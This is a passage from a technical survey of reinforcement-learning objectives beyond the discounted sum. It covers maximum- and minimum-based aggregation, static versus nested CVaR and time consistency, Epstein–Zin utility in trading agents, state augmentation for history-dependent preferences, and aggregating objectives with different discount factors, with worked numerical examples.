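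Veviurko and colleagues found larger differences in tasks where a robot or a ball has to reach a goal. In their maze, rewards in every k-th cell along the shortest path guide the ball, with larger rewards nearer the goal. They tested two standard algorithms, PPO and TD3, in ordinary versions and in versions that maximise the largest reward. The versions using the maximum learned to reach the goal for every k from 1 to 4, while the ordinary ones tended to settle for a poor policy as k increased. When some actions in the maze were replaced by random ones, the repaired method still worked, but a version of TD3 based on the 2020 recursion gave very inconsistent results. In two tasks where a robot arm has to push or slide a puck to a target, TD3 with the maximum learned to succeed and ordinary TD3 failed completely.

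One reason may be that the maximum relies less on the agent's own estimates. Under a sum, the target for each value always includes an estimate of future rewards, which keeps changing during training. Under a maximum, the target is the current reward whenever that reward exceeds the estimate of what follows. The success of these agents also depends on the task, because the maximum measures whether an agent reaches a goal once and ignores every penalty on the way.

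In a search problem where each action changes a design and the reward is the resulting improvement in its score, the sum of rewards measures how good the final design is, while the largest running total measures the best design found at any point. An agent that maximizes the largest running total can make a design worse for a while without penalty, and it does not need to learn when to stop. Nägele and colleagues used this objective to simplify diagrams of quantum processes, where ordinary PPO needed about twice as many training steps to reach the same performance. In a search for quantum error-correcting codes, the two objectives did about equally well. In preparing the states that such codes use, the new objective improved average performance over training by 3% to 62% across five tasks. Agents trained with it learned slowly at first when episodes lasted many hundreds of steps, probably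 because an agent that only makes the design worse receives no reward.

### Which objectives an agent can plan for

In 2020 Ruosong Wang and co-authors gave efficient algorithms for planning in deterministic environments with a large class of objectives, including the minimum, the maximum and the median. The algorithms round the rewards to a limited set of values and add information about past rewards to the state. Rounding makes the median manageable because, if rewards take only ten values, ten counts determine it. The objectives must not depend on the order of the rewards, which excludes discounting.

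In 2023 Wei Cui and Wei Yu kept the original state and replaced the sum in the Bellman equation with another operation. This suits network routing, where the slowest link limits the speed of the whole path. The objective must summarize the future in one number, so the method covers the minimum but not the mean. They proved that the method finds the best policy under conditions on the operation and the environment, and showed that it can fail in random environments. Tang and colleagues point out that Cui and Yu's operation also preserves order, the condition that the mean violates.

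Nägele and colleagues test this method on a two-step problem. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The goal is to maximise the expected value of the smaller of the two rewards. After a 1, the agent should gamble, which gives an expected minimum of 0.7 instead of 0. After a −1, it should take the sure 0, which gives −1 instead of −1.1. This policy has a value of −0.15. The method of Cui and Yu always takes the sure 0 and gets −0.5.

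Most of that loss comes from a wrong value for the end of the episode, which is a simpler cause than chance. Nägele and colleagues report that the method values the gamble at −0.2, which is 0.9·0 + 0.1·(−2). The end of the episode evidently counts as a reward of 0, so the gamble's payoff of 1 also counts as 0. With an initial value of ∞, as in the recipe of Tang and colleagues, the gamble would be worth 0.7. The agent would then always gamble and get −0.2. Ignoring the first reward therefore accounts for only 0.05 of the loss, and the wrong end value accounts for the other 0.30.

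For objectives outside these classes, researchers usually give the agent more information. Peng, Tian and Fain study nonlinear functions of several accumulated rewards, and their optimality equation depends on both the time and the rewards collected so far.

### Changing the rule for landers and walking robots

Tang and colleagues tested how different rules for aggregating rewards change an agent's behaviour when the rewards stay the same. They began with a grid of three rows and four columns, where each step has a small penalty that varies by cell and the goal gives a positive reward. For each rule, all three runs produced the same policy after 10,000 training steps. With the discounted maximum, the agent ignored the penalties and took a short path. With the minimum, it avoided the cells with the largest penalties, and with the mean, it favoured a high reward per step.

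Harder tests used TD3 on simulated machines: a lunar lander, a one-legged robot called Hopper and a four-legged robot called Ant. They compared five rules and averaged the results over four runs each:

- **Discounted sum.** The lander descended smoothly, and both robots learned to move well.
- **Discounted maximum.** All three machines moved too aggressively. The lander often risked a crash, Hopper lost its balance and Ant rolled over.
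- **Minimum.** The lander came down cautiously. Hopper applied no force and soon fell, and Ant stayed close to the ground until it collapsed.
- **Discounted sum plus discounted maximum.** The lander behaved much as it did under the sum, with a slightly greater risk of failure.
- **Discounted sum minus variance.** The lander stayed in the air until the mission ended. Ant moved steadily and stayed up for longer, but earned less.

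Hopper may stop using its joints under the minimum because its worst reward usually reflects the penalty for using them. The minimum also gives an agent no reason to prolong an episode, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Falling over is therefore harmless unless the fall itself brings a low reward. This makes the minimum a poor measure of caution in a task where each step upright is an achievement.

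The lander never lands because the variance penalty is so large. Suppose landing gives a reward of 100 and every other step gives 0. Two steps before the end, the discounted sum is 99, but the variance of (0, 100) is 2,500, so hovering for a score of 0 is much better. One step before the end, the remaining stream is just (100), which has no variance, so landing is better than hovering. But the agent never reaches that step because it always avoids the one before it. Tang and colleagues attribute the hovering to the large rewards and penalties for successful and failed landings. The units also matter, because multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the sum by ten but the variance by a hundred.

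These tests clearly show that the rule for combining rewards affects behaviour. They are weaker evidence that changing the rule is easier than changing the rewards, because under several of the new rules the machines fell over or never landed.

### Trading for a high Sharpe ratio

The last test uses market data from 2006 to 2021. An agent divides its money among 11 sector indices of the S&P 500. It trains on five years of data, and the next two years are used for evaluation and testing. The window then moves forward one year at a time, which gives ten training periods. Earlier methods used the differential Sharpe ratio, an approximation that turns the Sharpe ratio into a reward for each step. Tang and colleagues compared their recursion with this approximation and with the exact method of Nägele and colleagues, using five random seeds for each.

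| Method | Sharpe ratio in the test years |
|---|---|
| Recursive aggregation | 1.12 ± 0.92 |
| Exact Sharpe ratio, Nägele and colleagues | 0.48 ± 0.79 |
| Differential Sharpe ratio | 0.29 ± 1.22 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds. If the seeds are independent, the advantage of 0.64 over the exact method has a standard error of about 0.54 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.6 to 1.9. The advantage of 0.83 over the differential ratio has a standard error of about 0.68. Both results are consistent with the new method being equally good or worse. If the true advantage were 0.64, an 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 30 seeds per method.

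A year-by-year comparison could be more informative, because all three methods traded in the same years. Tang and colleagues report that their method was the best or "highly competitive" in eight of the ten test years. This is encouraging, but it does not show how often the method was the best, and neighbouring training periods share four of their five years.

It is also unclear why the recursion should do better. Their version of PPO scores each day's decision by the Sharpe ratio of the returns from that day onward, excluding earlier returns, so the best choice for the remaining days can differ from the best choice for the whole period. For example, returns of (4, 10) have a higher Sharpe ratio than returns of (1, 3), 2.33 against 2. But when an earlier return of 2 is included, (1, 3) gives the higher ratio, 2.45 against 1.57. Nägele and colleagues avoid this reversal by tracking past returns,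 so their method is closer to the stated objective.

Nägele and colleagues' results on the same task suggest that the choice of objective may not be what limits performance. During training, the exact Sharpe ratio led to a score of 13.33, compared with 10.51 for the differential version. In the test years the exact ratio gave no advantage, with a score of 0.51 ± 0.09 compared with 0.53 ± 0.26. They attribute the drop to both kinds of agent overfitting to the particular history of their training years.

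## Risk measures and Epstein–Zin utility in trained agents

The variance penalty and the Sharpe ratio in the previous section describe how rewards vary within one stream. A designer who worries about crashes or bankruptcy usually cares about something else, namely how much the return varies between the streams that chance may produce. The static way to make an agent care about this is to choose a risk measure ρ, a function that turns a probability distribution into one number, and apply it once to the whole return:

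ρ(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

The nested way applies ρ at every step to the uncertain value of what follows:

V = r + γρ(V′)

The nested form is a recursive utility with the risk measure ρ as its certainty equivalent. If ρ is the expected value, the nested and static forms give the same number. For most other risk measures they differ, and the static form can make an agent abandon its plans.

### A plan that lasts until the first coin falls

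Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a popular risk measure. At level α, it is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes, so α = 1 gives the mean and a very small α gives a value close to the worst outcome.

Suppose α = ½ and an agent tosses a fair coin. Heads pays 10. After tails, the agent chooses between a sure 4 and a second toss that pays 10 or 0.

| | Sure 4 after tails | Second toss after tails |
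|---|---|---|
| Returns as seen from the start | 10 or 4, equally likely | 10 with probability ¾, 0 with probability ¼ |
| CVaR at the start | 4 | (0 + 10)/2 = 5 |
| CVaR after tails | 4 | 0 |

At the start, the worst half of outcomes are those that follow tails, so the agent values each plan by its average payoff after tails and plans to toss again. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent applies the same rule to the second toss, counts only the worse half of its outcomes, and takes the 4 instead.

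Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give a similar example at α = 0.1, where one plan has the better CVaR at the start (0.7 against 0) but the worse CVaR later (−2 against 0). The problem matters in practice because some agents learn the whole distribution of the return and then pick the action with the best CVaR in each state.

An agent can keep to its plan by changing α as it goes. After tails it would use α = 1 and value the second toss at its mean of 5. But then its choice after tails depends on what heads would have paid. If heads had paid −10, the worst half of outcomes would all have been heads, and at the start the agent would not have cared what it did after tails.

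The nested agent plans from the start to take the 4, and it does. It satisfies the dynamic consistency axiom in Haskell (2026), *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*. Under this axiom, if one continuation is at least as good as another in every possible next state, it is also at least as good before that state is known. Static CVaR violates the axiom because it ranks the plan to take the sure 4 lower before the coin toss, even though the two plans are identical after heads and the sure 4 is better after tails. Haskell shows that this axiom and some further conditions lead to a step-by-step formula even when an agent's preferences depend on its past.

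### Which measures of the return survive

CVaR is only one risk measure, and others might do better. *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* (Kupper and Schachermayer, 2009) determines which valuations of a final payoff can be time-consistent. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Dadashi et al., 2019) examines which statistics of the return a Bellman step can update when the policy is fixed. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) examines which objectives an agent can optimise exactly by working backwards.

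| Theorem | Discounting | Other main assumptions | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kupper and Schachermayer | None, one payoff at the end | Only the payoff's distribution matters; a sure bonus raises the value by the same amount | Entropic certainty equivalents, including the mean and the worst case |
| Rowland and colleagues | γ below 1 | Finitely many statistics of the form E[h(Z)], where Z is the return | Moments: E[Z], E[Z²] and so on |
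| Marthe and colleagues | None, finite horizon | One objective, which changes continuously with the distribution | The mean and entropic certainty equivalents |

The exponential function keeps appearing because it lets an agent ignore the rewards it has already received. Suppose an agent ranks uncertain returns by E[f(Z)] and has already collected c. For c to leave its ranking unchanged, f must satisfy

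f(c + z) = a(c)f(z) + b(c)

with a(c) positive. Differentiating with respect to z gives f′(c + z) = a(c)f′(z), so moving c to the right multiplies the slope by the same factor everywhere. Among smooth increasing functions, only linear and exponential ones have this property.

An agent that works backwards should rank returns by an expected value E[f(Z)] because it chooses its action in each state without considering what would happen in the others. Marthe and colleagues show that this requires a form of the independence axiom, and a continuous objective that satisfies the axiom ranks returns by some expected utility. CVaR violates the axiom. If a coin flip determines the agent's next state, the return after heads can change which choice after tails gives the better overall CVaR.

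### Why no later valuation rescues CVaR

Kupper and Schachermayer do not assume that the agent uses the same formula at every step. They call a valuation c₀ time-consistent if there are any later valuations c_t such that

c₀(X) = c₀(c_t(X))

for every bounded payoff X. The later value on a branch may depend only on payoffs on that branch, which excludes the agent that adjusts α. New continuous randomness also has to arrive at every step. The theorem therefore concerns a rule for valuing all payoffs in a rich environment, and a particular small MDP may never expose the inconsistency.

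Independence follows from time consistency and law invariance, the assumption that only the distribution of the payoff matters. If a coin decides whether an agent faces lottery X or lottery Y, time consistency lets us replace X by its certainty equivalent. Law invariance means the timing of the coin toss doesn't matter. So replacing X by an equally good lottery leaves the mixture equally good. Under some continuity conditions, the valuation then has the form u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) for an increasing function u.

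If adding a sure bonus to a payoff must raise its value by exactly the amount of the bonus, only one parameter remains, the θ of the entropic formula. To see why one parameter is enough, let η be the sure amount that must be added to a small toss for +ε or −ε to make it worth exactly 0. Every later toss of the same size needs the same η. A random walk made of these compensated tosses is therefore always worth its current position, whatever rule the agent uses to stop it within a fixed time. Kupper and Schachermayer show that such stopped walks can approximate the distribution of any bounded payoff, so the values of tiny gambles determine the values of large ones.

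Their proof uses an infinite horizon. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove the result with only two periods, so shortening the horizon does not avoid it. They attribute its strength to law invariance, under which two payoffs with the same distribution are treated alike even if one becomes known tomorrow and the other stays uncertain until the end. Kreps and Porteus dropped this indifference to timing.

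### Evaluating a policy is easier than choosing one

Rowland and colleagues call a set of statistics Bellman closed if the agent can compute their values today from the current reward and their values in the next state, without knowing anything else about the distribution. The first two moments are closed. For a known reward r,

E[(r + γZ)²] = r² + 2rγE[Z] + γ²E[Z²]

An agent can therefore compute the variance of a fixed policy's return exactly. It can't generally find the policy with the lowest variance this way, because minimising variance violates independence.

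Medians are not closed, meaning that the median return before a transition cannot always be computed from the median returns of the possible next states. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent goes to state A, with median return 0, or state B, with median return 4. The median return before the toss is 4 if A pays 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 otherwise, while B always pays 4. But it is 0 if A always pays 0, while B pays 4 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise.

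Many successful agents still learn quantiles. Rowland and colleagues prove that adding more quantiles can make the average error as small as desired, but their bound is loose. With 200 quantiles, γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, it allows an average error of 302, although every return lies between −100 and 100. They note that the learned distributions are often accurate in practice.

Discounting excludes exponentials from Rowland and colleagues' list. An agent that tracks E[exp(λZ)] needs E[exp(λγZ′)] from the next state, then E[exp(λγ²Z″)] from the state after that, and so on. No finite set contains all of these statistics unless λ = 0. Without discounting, the coefficient λ stays the same at each step, so the list can include exponentials and products of powers and exponentials.

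The effect on optimisation is just as severe. If the agent uses the same smooth f at every step, f(c + γz) must rank returns in the same order as f(z). With c = 0, this forces the slope of f at z to equal its slope at γz, at γ²z and so on down to 0, so f must be linear. Optimising the worst case also remains possible, because the minimum of c + γZ is c plus γ times the minimum of Z. Marthe and colleagues' theorem excludes the worst case because it isn't continuous, since even an arbitrarily small chance of disaster lowers the minimum to the disaster's return.

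As the section on uncertainty showed, a discounting agent that reapplies the static entropic rule at each step may break its plans unless it multiplies θ by γ each time. With a fixed θ and γ = 0.99, the agent is 2.7 times as risk-averse after 100 steps, measured in first-step rewards. The direction of the inconsistency follows from a result in *Dynamic risk measures* (2010). When risk aversion rises over time, the agent accepts today any gamble it is certain to accept tomorrow, but it may refuse tomorrow a gamble it accepts today.

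### What nesting costs

Beiglböck and colleagues replace law invariance with a weaker condition, which requires two payoffs to have the same value only when their distributions match and information about them arrives in the same way. Apart from technical conditions, the time-consistent valuations are then exactly those built by nesting one-step risk measures, each of which can be any law-invariant measure. Nested CVaR is therefore allowed. The measure can differ from step to step, so the theorem gives a designer little help in choosing one.

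Nested CVaR can also make an agent extremely cautious. Suppose an agent receives 100 unless ten fair coins all land tails, in which case it receives nothing. The chance of receiving nothing is 1 in 1,024, and the static CVaR at α = ½ is 99.8. Now suppose the coins are tossed one at a time and the agent applies CVaR before each toss. After nine tails, the last toss gives 100 or 0 with equal chance, so its CVaR is 0. After eight tails, the next toss gives either 100 or a position worth 0, so its CVaR is also 0. The same calculation applies to every earlier toss, so the gamble is worth 0 at the start, and the agent would prefer a sure payment of 1.

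If all ten coins fell at once, the nested value would be 99.8 as well. The nested value depends on how many stages the outcome is revealed in, so halving the time step changes the agent's caution even when α stays the same. The value is also no longer the average of any easily described part of the return's distribution. In a simulation by Gagne and Dayan, a nested agent with α = 0.1 accepted a certain loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

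The entropic value avoids this when there is no discounting. With θ = 0.05, it is 97.3 for the ten coins, whether they are tossed together or one by one. This is a strong argument for using it if an agent's designer wants both consistency and a value that depends only on the distribution of the total. But its θ depends on the units of reward, unlike CVaR's α.

For the remaining measures, the choice depends on what the agent is for. If a designer has to meet a limit on the CVaR of a year's losses, a nested agent is consistent but optimises the wrong quantity. An agent that picks the action with the best static CVaR afresh in each state isn't guaranteed to optimise the right one either. Marthe and colleagues report that such agents sometimes reach a higher expected return or learn faster, and suggest that the altered objective acts as a form of exploration. These benefits may be a good reason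 to use such agents, but they aren't evidence that the agents control risk.

### Learning a certainty equivalent from samples

Nested measures are also harder to learn, partly because of the sampling bias that Peng and Guo point out. Estimating the risk in each next state by simulation would require simulations within simulations. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids nested simulation by using only measures that a network can learn by minimising a suitable loss, much as it learns a mean by minimising squared error.

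For the entropic form without discounting, a small change to Q-learning is enough. The agent averages exponentials and takes the logarithm afterwards:

Q ← −(1/θ) log[(1 − η) exp(−θQ) + η exp(−θ(r + max Q′))]

Here η is the learning rate and max Q′ is the best estimated value in the next state. For a coin toss with a reward of 10 or 0 and θ = 0.2, the estimate settles near the correct value of 2.83. The exponentials cause numerical trouble when returns vary widely. At θ = 1, the exponentials of two returns that are 50 apart differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹.

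*Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility Using First-order Conditions* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses separate neural networks to learn the value, the policy and the certainty equivalent. The certainty-equivalent network takes the state and a candidate action as inputs. The policy network learns to satisfy the equations that hold at an optimum, such as the condition that consuming slightly more today and slightly less tomorrow brings no gain. An earlier algorithm by Peng and Guo used a learned certainty equivalent to maximise the right-hand side of the Bellman equation directly.

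Trained networks solved saving problems with risk-sensitive and Epstein–Zin utility, a robust-control problem, and a model of an economy with changing volatility. The equations generally held to within 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ on new states, with larger errors near binding constraints. The learned policies closely matched those from value iteration where a comparison was possible. This is good evidence that networks can solve the recursion when the model is known. An agent that learns from market data must also estimate the probabilities.

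### Epstein–Zin values in a portfolio agent

Chang (2026), in *Portfolio Optimization under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning*, addresses that harder case. PPO and A2C both train a policy together with a critic, a network that predicts value. Chang replaces the critic's usual target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, with the Epstein–Zin formula. The program estimates the certainty equivalent by sampling K possible next states and taking a power mean of the critic's values for them. The listed settings are K = 10, β = 0.99, a relative risk aversion (RRA) of 5 and an elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) of 1.

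The data are daily prices of 110 exchange-traded funds in South Korea. Chang splits them into a training period and a later test period in ten ways, training on 50% to 90% of the data, with one run per split. The baselines are a discounted sum of portfolio returns, a reward that subtracts a variance penalty at each step, and random trading. In the table, drawdown is the largest fall from a previous peak, and the ± figures are standard deviations over the ten splits.

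| Agent | Sharpe ratio | Drawdown | Cumulative return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, discounted sum | 1.22 ± 1.07 | 12.3% | −6.5% |
| PPO, variance penalty | 1.43 ± 1.58 | 13.7% | −3.7% |
| PPO, Epstein–Zin | 2.07 ± 1.04 | 10.4% | 8.2% |
| A2C, discounted sum | 1.78 ± 4.05 | 11.3% | −8.3% |
| A2C, variance penalty | 2.61 ± 3.39 | 12.6% | −2.8% |
| A2C, Epstein–Zin | 2.48 ± 2.97 | 8.9% | 0.6% |
| Random trading, first set | 2.28 ± 1.27 | 6.7% | −0.1% |
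| Random trading, second set | 2.66 ± 1.17 | 6.7% | 1.7% |

Epstein–Zin targets beat the discounted sum on all three measures with both algorithms. However, random trading had a higher Sharpe ratio and a smaller drawdown than any version of PPO. Holding equal amounts of every fund, which had a Sharpe ratio of 2.3 to 2.7, also beat every version of PPO on that measure. Chang therefore claims only an improvement over the other PPO agents and advises caution because the results vary so much. The 95% confidence interval for PPO's gain of 0.85 in the Sharpe ratio would run from about −0.1 to 1.8 if the ten divisions were independent, but they are probably far from independent, since the test periods appear to overlap.

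Chang's test of different values of K casts doubt on whether risk aversion produced the gain. With K = 1, almost no risk aversion remains in the target, because the power mean of a single value is that value. Yet K = 1 gave a higher Sharpe ratio than K = 10 for all four training windows. With the longest window, the ratios were 4.00 for K = 1 and 1.52 for K = 10.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. One entry has a cumulative return of −0.79% and a Calmar ratio (annualised return divided by drawdown) of 5.56, but in a single run the two must have the same sign.

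The printed training rule is also flawed. It combines prediction errors from several steps, and the weight on the next step's error contains the factor 1 − RRA, which is −4 here. A better-than-expected outcome at the next step would therefore count against the current action. If the program follows the printed formula, the comparison provides little evidence about Epstein–Zin utility.

Even a correct version would hardly test what distinguishes Epstein–Zin utility from expected utility. The agent's "consumption" is recorded but never subtracted from its wealth, so there is no trade-off between spending now and later. The agent observes only its wealth and current holdings, and it pays no trading costs. If the sampled returns come from one fixed distribution, its best portfolio is the one with the highest certainty equivalent of the next day's growth. An expected-utility investor with an RRA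 of 5 would then choose the same portfolio, and changing the EIS would make no difference. The experiment would be more informative if spending reduced wealth and the agent observed signals that predict returns, because its choices today could then depend on how it values risks several steps ahead.

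## Preferences that depend on the past, and enlarging the state

Under the expected minimum, the mean and CVaR, the best choice can depend on rewards the agent has already received. The standard fix is to enlarge the state by adding whatever matters about the past. The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces this idea back at least to a 1977 paper on expected-utility control, which called the enlarged state a "summary space".

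### A running minimum, a running total and a habit

For the expected minimum, the missing fact is the smallest reward so far, m. The agent computes

V(s, m) = max over a of E[V(s′, min(m, r))]

and a finished episode is worth m. Take the earlier choice between a sure 2 and an even gamble on 10 or 1. If m = 2, the agent takes the sure 2, as before. If m = 8, the gamble is worth ½·8 + ½·1 = 4.5, so the agent gambles. These are now two different states, and an ordinary policy can choose differently in each.

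CVaR needs a running total and one further number. For a return Z, the CVaR at level α equals

max over b of b − (1/α)E[max(0, b − Z)]

For a fixed target b, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below b. This is an expected-utility problem, which the agent can solve step by step if the state includes the total reward so far. It then repeats the calculation for other targets and keeps the best. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced this use of the running total in 2011.

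In the coin example of the previous section, with α = ½, heads pays 10, and after tails the agent chooses between a sure 4 and another toss for 10 or 0. The best target is b = 10. After tails, the sure 4 falls short of the target by 6 and the toss by 5 on average, so the agent tosses, as it planned. It keeps to the plan because it minimises the average shortfall from a target fixed at the start, instead of applying CVaR afresh after tails.

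*Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) uses a similar device for value at risk, a quantile of the return. The number added to the state, λ, is a running target. An episode scores 1 if λ is at least zero when it ends and 0 otherwise, so the expected score is the probability that λ ends at or above zero.

With a habit, the past changes how much the agent enjoys later rewards. Haskell gives the example of an agent whose enjoyment depends on c − z, where c is today's consumption and z is a habit stock that follows

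z′ = αz + (1 − α)c

Take α = ½, no discounting, and an agent for whom a shortfall below the habit counts double. It compares two ways of spending the next two steps:

| Habit stock | 6, then 6 | 3, then 9 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | −2 + 5.5 = 3.5 | 3, then 9 |
| 8 | −4 − 2 = −6 | −10 + 3.5 = −6.5 | 6, then 6 |

The ranking of futures depends on past consumption, so separability fails. But the past matters only through z, so adding z to the state restores the recursion.

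### Deriving the state from the preferences

In each of these cases, a modeler had to find the right number to add. In the 2019 paper on discount factors, Pitis describes a construction that works for any preferences. Two histories belong to the same group if they end in the same state and the agent would rank all policies the same way after either. The groups serve as the new states, and preferences that start from a group no longer depend on anything earlier. There may be uncountably many groups even if the environment has finitely many states. As a practical counterpart, Pitis points to DRQN, an agent that uses a recurrent neural network to carry information from step to step.

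An agent must be able to update the groups for them to work as states. If two histories are in the same group, adding the same action and next state to both must leave them in the same group as each other. This follows if preferences over histories satisfy expected utility and dynamic consistency, but Pitis forms the groups before he introduces those axioms. Haskell makes the requirement part of the definition and does not assume expected utility.

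In Haskell's model, an agent chooses how much to consume at each of finitely many steps. The physical state is a Markov chain that the agent cannot influence, so its wealth, for example, has to be part of the memory. A plan f specifies consumption today and at each later step, given the states observed by then. The agent ranks pairs (h, f) of a history and a plan, which lets it compare the same plan after a happy past and after a traumatic one. There are six axioms:

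1. **Weak order.** The ranking of pairs is complete and transitive.
2. **Continuity.** Small changes in the plan or in past consumption never cause a jump in the ranking.
3. **Dynamic consistency.** If one continuation is at least as good as another in every possible next state, it is at least as good today.
4. **Terminal compatibility.** At the last step, the ranking agrees with a given value for each complete history.
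5. **Compensated monotonicity.** If two plans lead to equally good continuations in every next state, the one with more consumption today is strictly better.
6. **Weak separability.** The ranking of uncertain continuation values does not depend on today's consumption.

With a habit, consuming more today makes tomorrow's consumption less enjoyable. The fifth axiom therefore applies only after tomorrow's plan has made up for that loss, which is what "compensated" means here.

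Haskell adds a richness condition. It says that a continuous certainty equivalent represents the agent's ranking of risks, that it lies between the worst and best outcomes, and that some available plan delivers exactly that value in every next state. Together with the axioms, this gives

U(h, f) = W(h, c, M(h, U′))

Here c is today's consumption and U′ is the uncertain value of the continuation. The recursion is the same as in the section on uncertainty, except that the time aggregator W and the certainty equivalent M, which Haskell calls the risk aggregator, may now depend on the whole history. The result depends heavily on the richness condition, which assumes that a suitable certainty equivalent exists instead of deriving one from choices.

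History can enter through either aggregator, W or M. A habit enters through W, while the current beliefs of an agent learning which model of the world is right enter through M. In Haskell's example of anxiety, the agent's subjective probability of disaster enters M as a belief and W as a direct loss of enjoyment. Someone who observes only the agent's choices may be unable to tell whether pessimism or the unpleasantness of worrying explains them.

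### When two histories can share a state

The recursion on whole histories is correct but impractical. With three possible rewards per step, there are about 3.5 billion reward histories after 20 steps. Haskell merges two histories of the same length if

- they end in the same physical state,
- every plan is exactly as good after one as after the other, and
- they still pass this test after any common extension by one step.

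The third condition refers to the test one step later, so the calculation starts at the end and works backwards.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1, 2 or 3 at each of three steps and dislikes falling back. Let p be its highest earlier reward. A reward r is worth r minus any shortfall below p, except that the agent never misses anything above 2:

r − max(0, min(p, 2) − r)

Before the last step there are nine possible histories. The table gives the value of each possible last reward.

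| First two rewards | Last reward 1 | Last reward 2 | Last reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 2), (2, 1) or (2, 2) | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| any pair with a 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The last two rows agree, so eight of the nine histories merge, and (1, 1) stays separate. One step earlier, the histories are a single 1, 2 or 3. The 2 and the 3 merge because every plan for the remaining two steps has the same value after a 2 as after a 3, and any second reward after either leads to the merged group of eight. The 1 stays separate because the plan to receive 1 and then 1 is worth 2 after a 1 but 0 after a 2.

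The agent only needs to know whether it has ever received a reward of at least 2. Storing the highest reward so far would also give a correct recursion, but the stored variable would take three values when two are enough.

Haskell proves that no smaller state can support the recursion for the same utilities. Suppose some other state works and gives two histories the same label. Because the recursion uses only the label, every plan has the same value after both histories, and extending both in the same way gives them the same label again. The two histories therefore pass the merging test, so any state that works must separate all the histories that Haskell's state separates.

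Which state is smallest depends on how the agent compares lives with different pasts. Suppose half of all past rewards still count towards the value of the agent's life, and future rewards add up. The past total then never changes a decision, so Pitis's construction ignores it. Haskell's state has to include it, because the same plan has a higher value when the past total is higher. Pitis requires only that rankings of plans agree, while Haskell fixes the utility values, so Pitis's construction can merge more histories and need fewer states.

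Merging histories also accounts only for preferences, so if two merged histories leave the agent with different budgets, the state must include the budget too. The fifth axiom excludes the running minimum, because today's reward matters there only through its effect on m. Haskell's framework can still handle that case, because a modeler can also start by choosing the state and aggregators and obtain the Bellman recursion directly.

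All these results are for finite horizons, because the backward calculation must start from a last step. Haskell leaves infinite horizons with limited memory to later work.

### Objectives with different discount factors

An agent can need a larger state even when each of its goals depends only on the present. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted sums.

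| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.5 + 0.9 · 3 = 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 + 0.81 · 3 = 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again, and it ends up playing forever. This is the worst plan in the table, but working once and then playing forever, which is not in the table, is even worse, with a value of only 0.8.

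Pitis proves that this conflict is general. Suppose each objective satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, but the objectives may have different discount factors. Then no method that works for every set of such objectives can produce a combined preference over states and policies that meets three conditions. The combined preference must satisfy the same axioms and dynamic consistency, give every objective some influence, and satisfy Pareto indifference, which means it is indifferent between two prospects whenever every objective is.

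The proof calculates the same quantity in two ways. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, Pareto indifference and expected utility force the combined value to be a weighted sum of the individual values, with the same weights in every state. Let the agent take some action and then follow one of two policies, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences between these policies for the two objectives after the action. By the affine Bellman relation, the difference before the action is

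w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂

if one discounts each objective separately, and

γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂)

if one discounts the combined value with its own factor γ. These must be equal for every pair of policies. A pair with Δ₁ = 0 and Δ₂ ≠ 0 gives γ = γ₂, and a pair with Δ₂ = 0 and Δ₁ ≠ 0 gives γ = γ₁. So the two objectives must have the same discount factor.

The agent can keep to its plan by updating its weights. After each step, it multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. In the example, the weights after one step are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Play is then worth 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 and work 0.9 · 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent starts work as planned.

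To make this an ordinary decision process, Pitis adds one number yᵢ per objective to the state and updates it by

yᵢ ← yᵢγᵢ/γ

where γ is the discount factor of the combined objective. His theorem does not determine γ. If γ is 0.9, the reward for work stays at 0.3, while the reward for play falls from 0.5 to 0.28 and then to 0.15. Storing whole histories would require a number of states that grows exponentially with their length, whereas this method adds only one number for each objective.

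Pitis explains the result by saying that the agent must keep track of past play, but in this example the agent only needs to count steps. Both discount factors are constant, so the weights depend only on how many steps have passed. An agent that worked at the first step by mistake would also work at the second. The agent's past actions matter only when the discount factors depend on states and actions.

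The changing weights give the first step permanent control. After ten steps, the weight of play relative to work has fallen to 0.3% of its initial value, even though an agent that judged afresh would still want to play. Pitis compares the steps to generations and sees no reason why later ones should carry out the wishes of the first. As a compromise, he proposes historical discounting, in which the agent moves its weights part of the way back towards their current fresh values at every step:

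yᵢ ← η(yᵢγᵢ/γ) + (1 − η)wᵢ

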